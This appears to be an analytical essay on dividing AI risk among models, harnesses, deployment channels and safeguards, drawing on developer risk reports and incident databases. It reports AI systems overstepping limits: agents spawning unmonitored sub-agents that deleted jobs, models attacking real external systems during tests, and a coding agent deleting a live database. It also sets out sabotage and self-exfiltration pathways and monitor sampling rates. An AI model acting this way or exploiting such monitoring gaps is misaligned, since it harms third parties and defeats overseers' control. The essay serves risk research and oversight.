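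Features, which are smaller still, are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular idea, such as a disease or a city. Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. The list depends on researchers' choices, such as how long to make it, and one feature in a short list may split into several in a longer one. An analyst who divided the risk among features would therefore get different shares from two equally reasonable lists.

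Rathi and Radford used features for a more modest purpose, to help identify which text to remove from training data. They selected 600 features related to medicine in an existing LLM, used them to label medical words, and trained their filter's classifier on those words. They still had to train new models without the removed text. Switching off a head or a feature can show its effect on an answer, but none of these studies links that effect to the probability of a catastrophe.

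### How new boundaries change the shares

Because no boundary is clearly correct, whoever draws it can change everyone's share. Suppose A's developer sells A and the harness T together and registers them as one product. The product adds 5 points alone and 4 when added after B, so its Shapley value is 4.5. B adds 2 points alone and 1 when added after the product, so its value is 1.5. The table compares this grouping with the others.

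| Products on the list | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| A, B, T | 2.25, 1.75, 2.00 |
| A with T, B | 4.50, 1.50 |
| A with B, T | 4.25, 1.75 |
| B with T, A | 4.00, 2.00 |

Every row has the same products and a total risk of 6 points. B's share falls from 1.75 to 1.5 only because A and T are now registered under one name, which raises their owner's share from 4.25 to 4.5.

The quarter of a point comes from the interaction among all three products, which was −1.5. When the products are listed separately, each gets a third of this reduction, so any two together get 1 point. If two are registered as one, the reduction is split in half and the combined product gets only 0.75. If the interaction had raised the risk instead, registering two products as one would have lowered their joint share.

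A company that owned both A and T would therefore prefer to list them separately, while a company with interchangeable models would prefer to merge them. The ten interchangeable models in the earlier example share 5 points equally, so each gets 0.5. If two of them become one product, nine products share the 5 points, and the merged product gets 0.56 points instead of the 1 point the two had together. If a company instead registers two versions of its one model as separate products, eleven products share the points, and the company's share rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

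Counting only marginal risk creates the opposite incentive. If A's developer sells two interchangeable versions and measures the risk each adds when the other is already available, each version adds zero points instead of 2. Developers can avoid the 3-point limit on individual products just as easily, because A and T exceed it as a bundle but not separately.

A regulator can remove some of these incentives by assessing everything a company controls as one unit. In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value that first divides the total among groups and then divides each group's share among its members. If A and T form a group, they get 4.5 points together, of which A gets 2.375 and T gets 2.125. Their owner can't change their combined share by splitting either product further. But somebody still has to decide what belongs in each group, which is hard when independent programmers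 build a harness mainly for one company's model.

### When a modified model is a new one

Regulators also need a boundary to determine which company is responsible for a model after somebody changes it. The European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the AI Act. Under the guidelines, anything the original provider does to a model after its large initial training run, whether before or after release, is part of the same model, including producing new checkpoints or fine-tuned variants.

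A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

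Applying this test is much easier than measuring risk, but computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether dangerous knowledge would return by training a model further on 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in its original training. That share is roughly 600 times smaller than the one-third threshold. A company could therefore make a change that matters a great deal for safety and stay far below the threshold. Teaching a model Finnish might take enough computing power to cross it while adding almost no risk.

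A harness doesn't count towards the threshold if it leaves the weights unchanged. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model with added parts such as a user interface. Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter harness would therefore be the same model under the guidelines, even though their scores differ by 37 points.

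## How much the deployment channel changes the risk

The European guidelines treat GPT-6 Astra as one model whichever harness surrounds it. People can also reach the same weights through several deployment channels. A deployment channel is a route to a model, together with the safeguards and permissions that apply to that route. A developer may offer a model to the public behind strict filters, give a few laboratories access with looser filters, and let its own staff run the model on the company's most sensitive computers. An estimate of "the risk from the model" combines the risks from all these channels.

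### Seven ways to reach a model

The table describes typical arrangements, which vary between developers.

| Channel | Who can reach the model | What it can act on | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Almost anyone with an account | Text, files and the tools in the app | Conversations, within privacy limits | Yes, one account at a time |
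| API | Customers' programs and their users | Whatever the customer connects | Requests and answers, if the contract allows it | Yes |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company's customers | Often a business's own data and systems | Depends on the deal with the cloud company | Yes, usually through the cloud company |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | The same as the API, with fewer forbidden subjects | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
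| Internal use | The developer's staff and their AI agents | Code, training data and computing clusters | Everything in principle, a sample in practice | Yes, unless a copy escapes control |
| Test environments | The developer's testers and outside partners | A simulated network, if the isolation works | Full records, which staff may read only later | Yes, by stopping the test |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anything the user connects | Nothing on users' own machines | No |

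A developer's ability to detect misuse also depends on how long it keeps records. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. The company has caught several people misusing a customer's account only by looking across many requests. A customer whose contract forbids keeping data therefore presents a different risk from other API customers, even with the same model and filters.

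Under vetted access, a developer relaxes some limits on what a model will answer and relies more on controlling who can use it. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers' limits after staff check that their organisation is legitimate, complies with company policy and protects its information. In a plan from October 2024 that it still publishes, Anthropic (2026) says this vetting compensates for the weaker safeguards.

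Whether vetting users fully compensates for removing filters depends on how many users each channel has and how much risk each user adds. Suppose a public app has a million users, of whom 100 want help with an attack, and the filters stop all but five of them. The developer also gives 500 vetted organisations an unfiltered version, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it or losing control of its account, so this channel helps 0.5 attackers on average. The vetted channel adds a tenth as much risk as the app in total, but each organisation adds 200 times as much as an app user. A developer that wants to reduce the total should improve the app's filters first, while one deciding whether to admit another 10,000 organisations should look at the risk per organisation.

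Anthropic's contractors turned out to be another channel. The Next Web reports that the switch that turned off their biological filters also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped the kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. When the company later reviewed the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it acknowledged that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A breakdown by channel would therefore have assigned this one no share of the risk.

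### The same weights behind different filters

According to ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is open to the public and has classifiers that block more requests. Mythos 5 is available by invitation through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. Anthropic held the model back from general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready, because pre-release tests had shown a large advance in hacking ability.

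When one model is deployed through two channels, an analyst can enter its weights once and record each channel's users, safeguards and permissions separately. Listing the channels as separate products would repeat the problem of splitting one model to change its share of the risk, and combining them into one product would hide the difference that matters most for misuse.

OpenAI also divides access by channel. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber functions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A single risk figure for Astra would have to average over two groups of users who can do very different things with it.

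Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 keeps the weights fixed and changes the channel. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did the reverse, comparing two OpenAI models with the same safeguard settings. The Next Web describes the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

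The difference of 22.9 percentage points comes from changing the model, but its size depends on the channel. Suppose the classifiers, when switched on, stopped 99% of such attacks by either model. The rates would then be 0.29% for Astra and 0.06% for Sol, a difference of less than a quarter of a percentage point, but Astra would still be nearly five times as likely to complete an attack. The ratio carries over between channels only if the safeguards stop the same share of both models' attacks, and a more capable model may be better at getting past them.

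### Eight pathways to sabotage

Anthropic's February Risk Report divides the risk of sabotage, in which an AI model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, into eight pathways. In the table, frequency is how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe by that pathway, and complexity is how difficult the hardest action would be. The last two columns give the weight Anthropic places on two reasons for thinking a catastrophe is unlikely: the model doesn't seem inclined to cause one, and monitoring would catch the attempt.

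| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | No inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing deliberately poor work on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
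| Copying its weights to an outside computer and operating alone | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy on Anthropic's computers | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manipulating decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

The first six pathways mostly concern Anthropic's own use of its models. The company expects a substantial fraction of the total sabotage risk to come from this channel because its staff are likely to give models powerful permissions earlier than anyone else, and the models work close to large computing clusters and to the research that shapes later models. For misuse, by contrast, the public is usually seen as the main concern and employees as the safest users.

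Use inside other AI developers could lead to similar sabotage, but Anthropic can see much less of that use. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing frontier models, though privacy limits how well it can enforce them. Anthropic judges that governments account for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers. It takes some comfort from governments' caution in adopting new technology, but says it would have to reconsider the assessment if a major government came to rely so heavily on a Claude model that the model could influence high-stakes decisions. Such reliance could develop without any change to the model's weights.

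These statements give a rough order but no percentages, and the pathways overlap too much for an analyst to add up their risks. For example, a flaw that one model hides in Anthropic's code could help a later model copy itself outside the company. Criminals might then obtain the copy, which would add to the misuse risk that Anthropic assesses separately. Anthropic also describes the eight outcomes as steps towards a catastrophe rather than catastrophes, so an analyst would still need to estimate what would follow from each.

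*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes nine pathways in that work. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used six. It dropped the two pathways through other organisations because it had released the model to only a few customers.

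Even with those channels closed, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's overall risk higher than that of earlier models because it was more capable and worked with more autonomy inside the company. A restricted release can remove much of the risk from outside users without reducing the internal risk.

### Protection levels and special variants

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic instead divided its models by level of protection, known as the AI Safety Level (ASL). In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model under ASL-3, which includes real-time classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, vetting for exempt users and controls against theft of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable under ASL-2, which relies mainly on training the model to refuse and on channels for reporting problems. Sonnet 4 has noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry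 than Opus 4.6.

This division helps Anthropic check that each group has enough protection. But an analyst can't use it to separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards, because the stronger model always has the stronger protections. Separating them would also require estimates for Opus 4.6 with ASL-2 protections and Sonnet 4 with ASL-3 protections. If Opus 4.6 turned out to be safer than Sonnet 4 as deployed, its classifiers would be the reason, and the analyst could infer little about the risk from an unfiltered copy.

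Anthropic assessed two variants separately for sabotage risk, both lightly fine-tuned versions of ordinary products. One is a version of Claude Opus with reduced refusals, which staff use to test for dangerous abilities and to produce training data for classifiers. The other is a Claude Gov model for government use, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic could cover most of its other models with the main analysis because they behave much like Opus 4.6, are much weaker, or have fewer opportunities to do harm, which is least true of these two variants.

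Both variants differ from the public model in their deployment channel as well as their weights. The reduced-refusal model lacks a safeguard that the public model has, but it is intended for people doing safety work. Multiplying its rate of dangerous answers by the public model's number of users would estimate the risk of a deployment that doesn't exist.

### A formula for misalignment, and Model 2

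By August, Anthropic had replaced the loose list of reasons with a formal risk model. As Mowshowitz explains, it counts a computation inside an AI model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. For misalignment that arises by accident and works through the eight pathways, the formula is

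$$R=\sum_k P_k\,H_k\,U_k.$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of type $k$ occurs, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The three types are misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Anthropic argues separately that little risk comes from other pathways or from people who deliberately corrupt a model.

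The formula splits the risk by type of misalignment, so no term represents a channel. Channels affect the risk mainly through $U_k$. Anthropic's argument that it would stop most harm from accidental misalignment assumes that a model would have to misbehave several times and that staff would notice at least one attempt. The chance of noticing varies greatly across the company's internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor examines 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tool use.

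Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts at something harmful. The chance that at least one is sampled is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, on the first route, which samples 25%, and $1-0.998^{10}$, or about 2%, on the second, which samples 0.2%. The chance of noticing an attempt would be lower, because a monitor can misjudge what it examines. Other monitors may help, but a single value of $U_k$ for all internal use would hide a large difference between the routes. The same blog reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred on the second route.

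In another internal case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. No automated monitor covered these agents, so staff found out from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no record that could confirm this.

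Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also questions the line between misalignment in many situations and misalignment in a few, because the few might include any situation in which a model is confident that nobody is testing it, which would cover most of its real work. He rejects the claim that Anthropic is somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment it doesn't know about, because such misalignment would already have escaped the checks needed to limit it. If he is right, $U_k$ for that type should be close to 1, and the argument for low risk depends almost entirely on $P_k$.

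The most capable system in the August assessment is Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Because the public can't use Model 2, it adds little to the risk that an outsider gets help with a weapon, unless somebody steals it. It can still contribute to sabotage through any of the six internal pathways, and Anthropic's staff may rely on it more because it is good at research.

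Keeping a model internal may also mean that it gets less testing. The Next Web notes that Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. A rule that applied only when a developer releases a model to customers would not cover internal use, although Anthropic considers it a main source of sabotage risk.

### When a test environment fails

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth, from January, and has since published an assessment of what went wrong. An outside partner had built all the tests. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for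 such tests.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it put more of the blame on the models and less on the faulty tests. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had kept pursuing their tasks even when this could do harm.

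The investigators reran the models from points within the original records and changed the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The original instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, so better instructions might have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but would probably have done less to restrain Mythos 5. The same faulty test can therefore account for more of one model's behaviour than of another's.

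Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. This gives three ways to estimate what would have changed the outcome:

| Change | Estimated reduction in such incidents |
|---|---|
| Isolate the test from the internet | All |
| Add Fable 5's cyber classifiers | All three of the July incidents |
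| Replace Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 | About five eighths, in the simulation |

As with Fussell-Vesely importance, these reductions add up to far more than 100%, so they can't serve as shares, but they are still useful for deciding what to fix. Isolation and classifiers look more effective than a better model, but each can fail, as the isolation did. The last estimate is the weakest because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

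The open connection alone was not enough to cause an attack. The three July incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other tests may have had a solution inside the simulation, which would have given the model no reason to look elsewhere. The low rate is therefore compatible with the 80% rate in a simulation built to reproduce the worst conditions.

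Unauthorised actions also occurred without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5, again without cyber safeguards, took such actions using internet access that the testers had deliberately provided. ai.rud.is reports unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs across several models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These are counts of actions rather than runs, so they don't show how often either model's runs included unauthorised actions.

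The two cases suggest that an estimate of future risk should define the hazardous channel more narrowly, as a test of hacking skill with safeguards off and a route to the real internet. That channel adds nothing to the risk from a consumer app, where other safeguards apply and Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely. If the estimate assigned these incidents to "Mythos 5" in general, Fable 5 would look equally responsible because it has the same weights.

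### Open weights and the other channels

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't control who uses the model or whether they keep its safeguards. A user can choose not to run a separate classifier, and can try to undo refusal training by training the model further. Filtering the training data works better because it doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, though O'Brien and colleagues showed that enough further training can restore some of the missing knowledge. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it.

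An open channel also makes safeguards on the other channels less useful. Suppose that 100 attackers a year seek help from a model through an API, and its safeguards stop all but five. If the developer then publishes the weights, and 60% of the 95 stopped attackers can run the model themselves, another 57 get help, for a total of 62.

Before the open release, improving the API's safeguards to stop 99 of the 100 attackers would have cut the number who get help from five to one. After the release, the same improvement cuts that number only from 62 to about 60, because most of the attackers it newly stops use the downloaded copy instead. A fair account would attribute this loss of protection to the open release, even though the safeguards would be working better than ever according to the API's own records.

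The same reasoning applies across companies. According to the blog ai.rud.is, some openly available models, such as GLM 5.3, are as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If so, restricting Mythos 5 provides little protection. However, the blog gives no test results to support the comparison, and even a modest gap in ability could matter a great deal if an attack has one especially difficult step.

Closed weights can also be stolen. Anthropic's ASL-3 security is designed to stop criminal gangs, activists and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. As the company tightens its checks on customers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive, according to ai.rud.is, because a stolen copy has no classifiers. Attackers can also train another model on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts a significant quantity for this purpose.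 Stricter rules on one channel may therefore move some risk to another, in which case an analyst who measured only the first would overstate the benefit.

### What forecasters think safeguards are worth

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk tried to estimate the value of such restrictions. The median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% with highly capable LLMs. The median forecast with those LLMs fell to about 0.4% if developers kept the weights private and added safeguards against attempts to trick the models, and if companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen their orders and customers.

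On these figures, the package removes 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that the capabilities add. This effect is much larger than most differences between models in this literature, and it suggests that the experts think the danger depends heavily on access. The figures are still judgements about hypothetical conditions, and the institute's follow-up did not test the protections.

The package also combines a choice of channel with a safeguard on that channel and a control outside AI, DNA screening. Suppose, for illustration, that screening alone would lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.9%, the two AI measures alone would lower it to 0.8%, and all three together would lower it to 0.4%. Screening would remove 0.6 points if it came first and 0.4 if it came second, while the AI measures would remove 0.7 or 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.5 points for screening and 0.6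 for the AI measures. If screening alone lowered the risk to 0.5% and the combined result stayed at 0.4%, the Shapley values would be 0.7 points for screening and 0.4 for the AI measures.

Private weights and safeguards are even harder to separate. Keeping the weights private does little to prevent misuse if the API answers every question, and API filters do little if anyone can download an unfiltered copy. To isolate the channel's effect, forecasters would have to estimate the risk with open weights and then with private weights but no filters, keeping DNA screening in both cases. They would also have to consider how often a private channel fails, because an attacker who steals the weights or finds a platform where someone has left the filters off has only DNA screening left to get past.

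## Whether the data can support an attribution

The 1.1 points of risk that forecasters credited to safeguards are a judgement about a hypothetical world. An analyst would need six kinds of data to replace such judgements with measurements.

| What the analyst needs | Possible sources | Who holds them | Are they public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of each model through each channel | Account records, API traffic, surveys | Developers and cloud companies; nobody for downloaded copies | A few broad summaries |
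| Harmful attempts, and the share that monitors detect | Misuse investigations, police records, planted test cases | Developers, police and victims | Some cases and counts, rarely a detection rate |
| Attackers' success with and without AI | Controlled trials, records of past attacks | Evaluators, developers and security firms | Some trials, often with novices |
| Tests that change one component at a time | Repeated runs with different weights, safeguards or harnesses | Developers, and outside testers with enough access | A few comparisons |
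| Harm per event | Insurance claims, court records, victims' accounts | Insurers, victims and governments | Partly, and sources disagree |
| Dependence between components | Joint tests, lists of shared suppliers and training data | Many separate companies | Mostly results on exam questions |

A developer choosing between two filters for its own API needs only its own records and a test of each filter, but dividing a total among companies requires data for all six rows for every company, measured in the same way. Most of the data for even the first row is missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure is limited overall and researchers often have to rely on surveys and voluntary reports to work out where companies use models.

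New laws will give regulators more data than they will give the public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting rules. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a few developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither state's law requires public disclosure.

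The EU reports could be useful for attribution because a draft of the Code of Practice, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), would have developers report the chain of events behind an incident and an analysis of its root cause. Near misses, which are failures that somebody catches before they do harm, would be more numerous than disasters. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting them, but *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) finds less standardised practice in medical AI and content moderation. It recommends asking the organisations that run AI systems for their audit data.

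### Experiments, incident records and expert judgment

Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence for risk models into experiments, historical records and expert judgment. They would like analysts to combine all three, but they consider how to do so an open problem.

Benchmarks are the most common experiments, but they measure ability rather than risk. Many are now saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. If two models score 98% and 99%, the test can't show whether one of them would help an attacker far more than the other. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Workshop participants wanted benchmarks designed for specific attacks, and welcomed open-ended tests closer to real conditions, such as AISI's cyber ranges.

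Incident records describe real events, but they seldom show what the AI contributed, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources.

Expert judgment can fill the gaps, though collecting it properly is slow and expensive. Experts also struggle to give informed estimates without experiments or incidents to calibrate against, so their judgment isn't fully independent of those two kinds of evidence. Using LLMs to imitate experts is cheaper but introduces circularity, because an AI system then helps estimate the danger from AI systems.

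### The disappearing baseline

All three kinds of evidence will become less useful for estimating uplift as AI spreads. SaferAI could start from the 6.4% success rate of gangs that attacked small firms without AI. Once most gangs use AI, some in ways that investigators can't see, nobody will be able to observe an updated rate.

Suppose gangs succeed 12% of the time in 2029. If defences have improved and a gang without AI would have succeeded only 4% of the time, AI adds 8 percentage points. If defences have become worse and the figure would have been 9%, AI adds 3 points. The attack records would be the same in both cases.

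Jackson and colleagues think the only way to estimate uplift may eventually be to recruit people and give AI to some of them. Such trials solve only part of the problem, because volunteers differ from criminal gangs. People who have always worked with AI may also do worse without it than attackers did before it existed, which would make the uplift look too large. Comparing two current models doesn't require an AI-free baseline, so marginal risk relative to existing models will remain easier to study than the total effect of AI.

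### What incident databases record about the model

The main public databases differ in what they record about the product involved in an incident. The table draws on a comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) and on *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), which lists the fields of the first two databases as of January 2025.

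| Database | Relevant information | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Alleged developer and deployer, but no field for the product's name | Public reports, mostly news |
| AIAAIC | Names of the system, developer and deployer | Public sources |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Type and severity of harm, people affected, country | Grouped news stories |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Causes and types of harm | AIID's records, classified again |
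| Agent Incident Registry | How the agent worked, who or what acted, which safeguards applied, the outcome | Public disclosures about agents |

A system's name is not enough to identify its weights. If a shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice, a report may name the shop and the firm that built the chatbot but omit the company whose model generated the answer. Even when a report names "ChatGPT", the checkpoint, filters and tools may be unknown. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds that incident databases lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need, which usually only developers and deployers have. Combining databases is of limited help, since *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found only six compatible fields in AIID and AIAAIC.

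Research based on these records has the same gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents to see whether companies had disclosed the relevant risks to investors. It linked each incident to the provider and deployer of the AI system, and left out suppliers of components such as a general-purpose model. Adding the suppliers did not change its results, but those results concern disclosure and provide little evidence of how harm divides between a chatbot's maker and its supplier.

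OpenAI appeared in more of the incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. This may reflect its very large number of users, its fame or the danger of its products. The databases rely on the media and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world, so they can't separate these explanations.

The Agent Incident Registry is more detailed. Its 487 records cover events disclosed between 2022 and 2026 and distinguish real harm from demonstrations. In one record, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database while changes were banned. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. In 113 records, it was debatable whether the agent had acted, a person had acted on its output, or someone had attacked the agent.

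The registry contains 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, and 24% of them involved real harm. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because nobody knows how many times agents worked without incident. The 24% figure also depends on who publishes. It rises to 40% if we leave out the ten websites that were most often the first source for a case. Among fully autonomous agents, 54% of cases involved harm, compared with 8% among assistants. Autonomy may not explain this difference, because many more of the assistant cases came from researchers demonstrating a weakness.

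A single company's disclosure can greatly change the number of recorded cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Of the twelve, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite entries that accounted for nearly all the cases. One of the composite entries was based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. A company that publishes such figures can therefore appear responsible for thousands more cases than a competitor that doesn't.

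### When better detection looks like more harm

Developers' misuse reports have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents, uses company figures such as Anthropic's counts of banned accounts. It warns that these figures partly measure investment in detection, because a company that looks harder finds more violations. The criteria for a ban may also change from year to year. A count of bans shows which company's service people misused, but not which model they used or whether they could have done the same with another company's model.

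Differences in detection rates can greatly change an attribution. Suppose that investigators know of 40 incidents involving a model's API and 5 involving an open-weight model. They detect 80% of API incidents, because the developer keeps records, but only 5% of open-weight ones. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives estimates of 50 API incidents and 100 open-weight ones.

| Channel | Known incidents | Detection rate | Estimated incidents | Share of known | Share of estimated |
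|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 40 | 80% | 50 | 89% | 33% |
| Open weights | 5 | 5% | 100 | 11% | 67% |

The correction reverses the ranking, but it depends heavily on the assumption that investigators detect 5% of open-weight incidents. If they detect 10%, the two channels are equal, and if they detect only 2%, the API's share falls to 17%. Even if the 5% is exactly right, the API's share could be anything from 18% to 61% because of chance, since five known open-weight incidents are compatible with a long-run average of about 1.6 to 11.7.

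A developer can estimate its own detection rate by having testers misuse the API and counting how many of them its monitors catch, but nobody can do this for copies of a model on private computers. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed from how many appear in both of two independent samples, and one might try the same with two incident databases. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their 602 candidate records, but warn that they can't use duplicates to estimate how many events they missed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

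*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as more incidents go unreported. Suppose investigators somehow know that 150 incidents occurred but not which channel the missing 105 used. The API's share could then be anywhere from 27% (40 of 150) to 97% (145 of 150). This range accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to guide a decision about either channel.

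Trends can be more reliable than shares. If the detection rate stays constant, a rise in known open-weight incidents from 50 to 100 probably means the true number doubled, even if nobody knows the rate. But detection rates can change as journalists gain or lose interest, and usage may have doubled too. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately before judging whether a system has become more dangerous.

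Developers hold the best evidence of misbehaviour by AI systems themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looked for signs of AI deception in posts on the social network X. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can tell by how much without developers' internal monitoring records.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR saw some of this internal evidence when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The section rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models as very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

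The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but noted that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. The survey's introduction also described it as a way of ruling a higher danger level in or out, and one table contained questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".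 METR already doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its earlier trials with software developers.

METR also questioned inferring risk from ability. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress might accelerate dangerously even though AI had not fully replaced anyone.

Even so, METR agreed with the "very low" rating. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Much of the additional evidence exists because customers could use Opus 4.6. Outsiders have far less evidence about a model that its developer keeps internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

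Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. The August report had less outside scrutiny of this kind. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not.

Reviewing one company's report also can't show how its risk compares with another's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a first step towards such comparisons. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally.

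### A dashboard with adjustable grades

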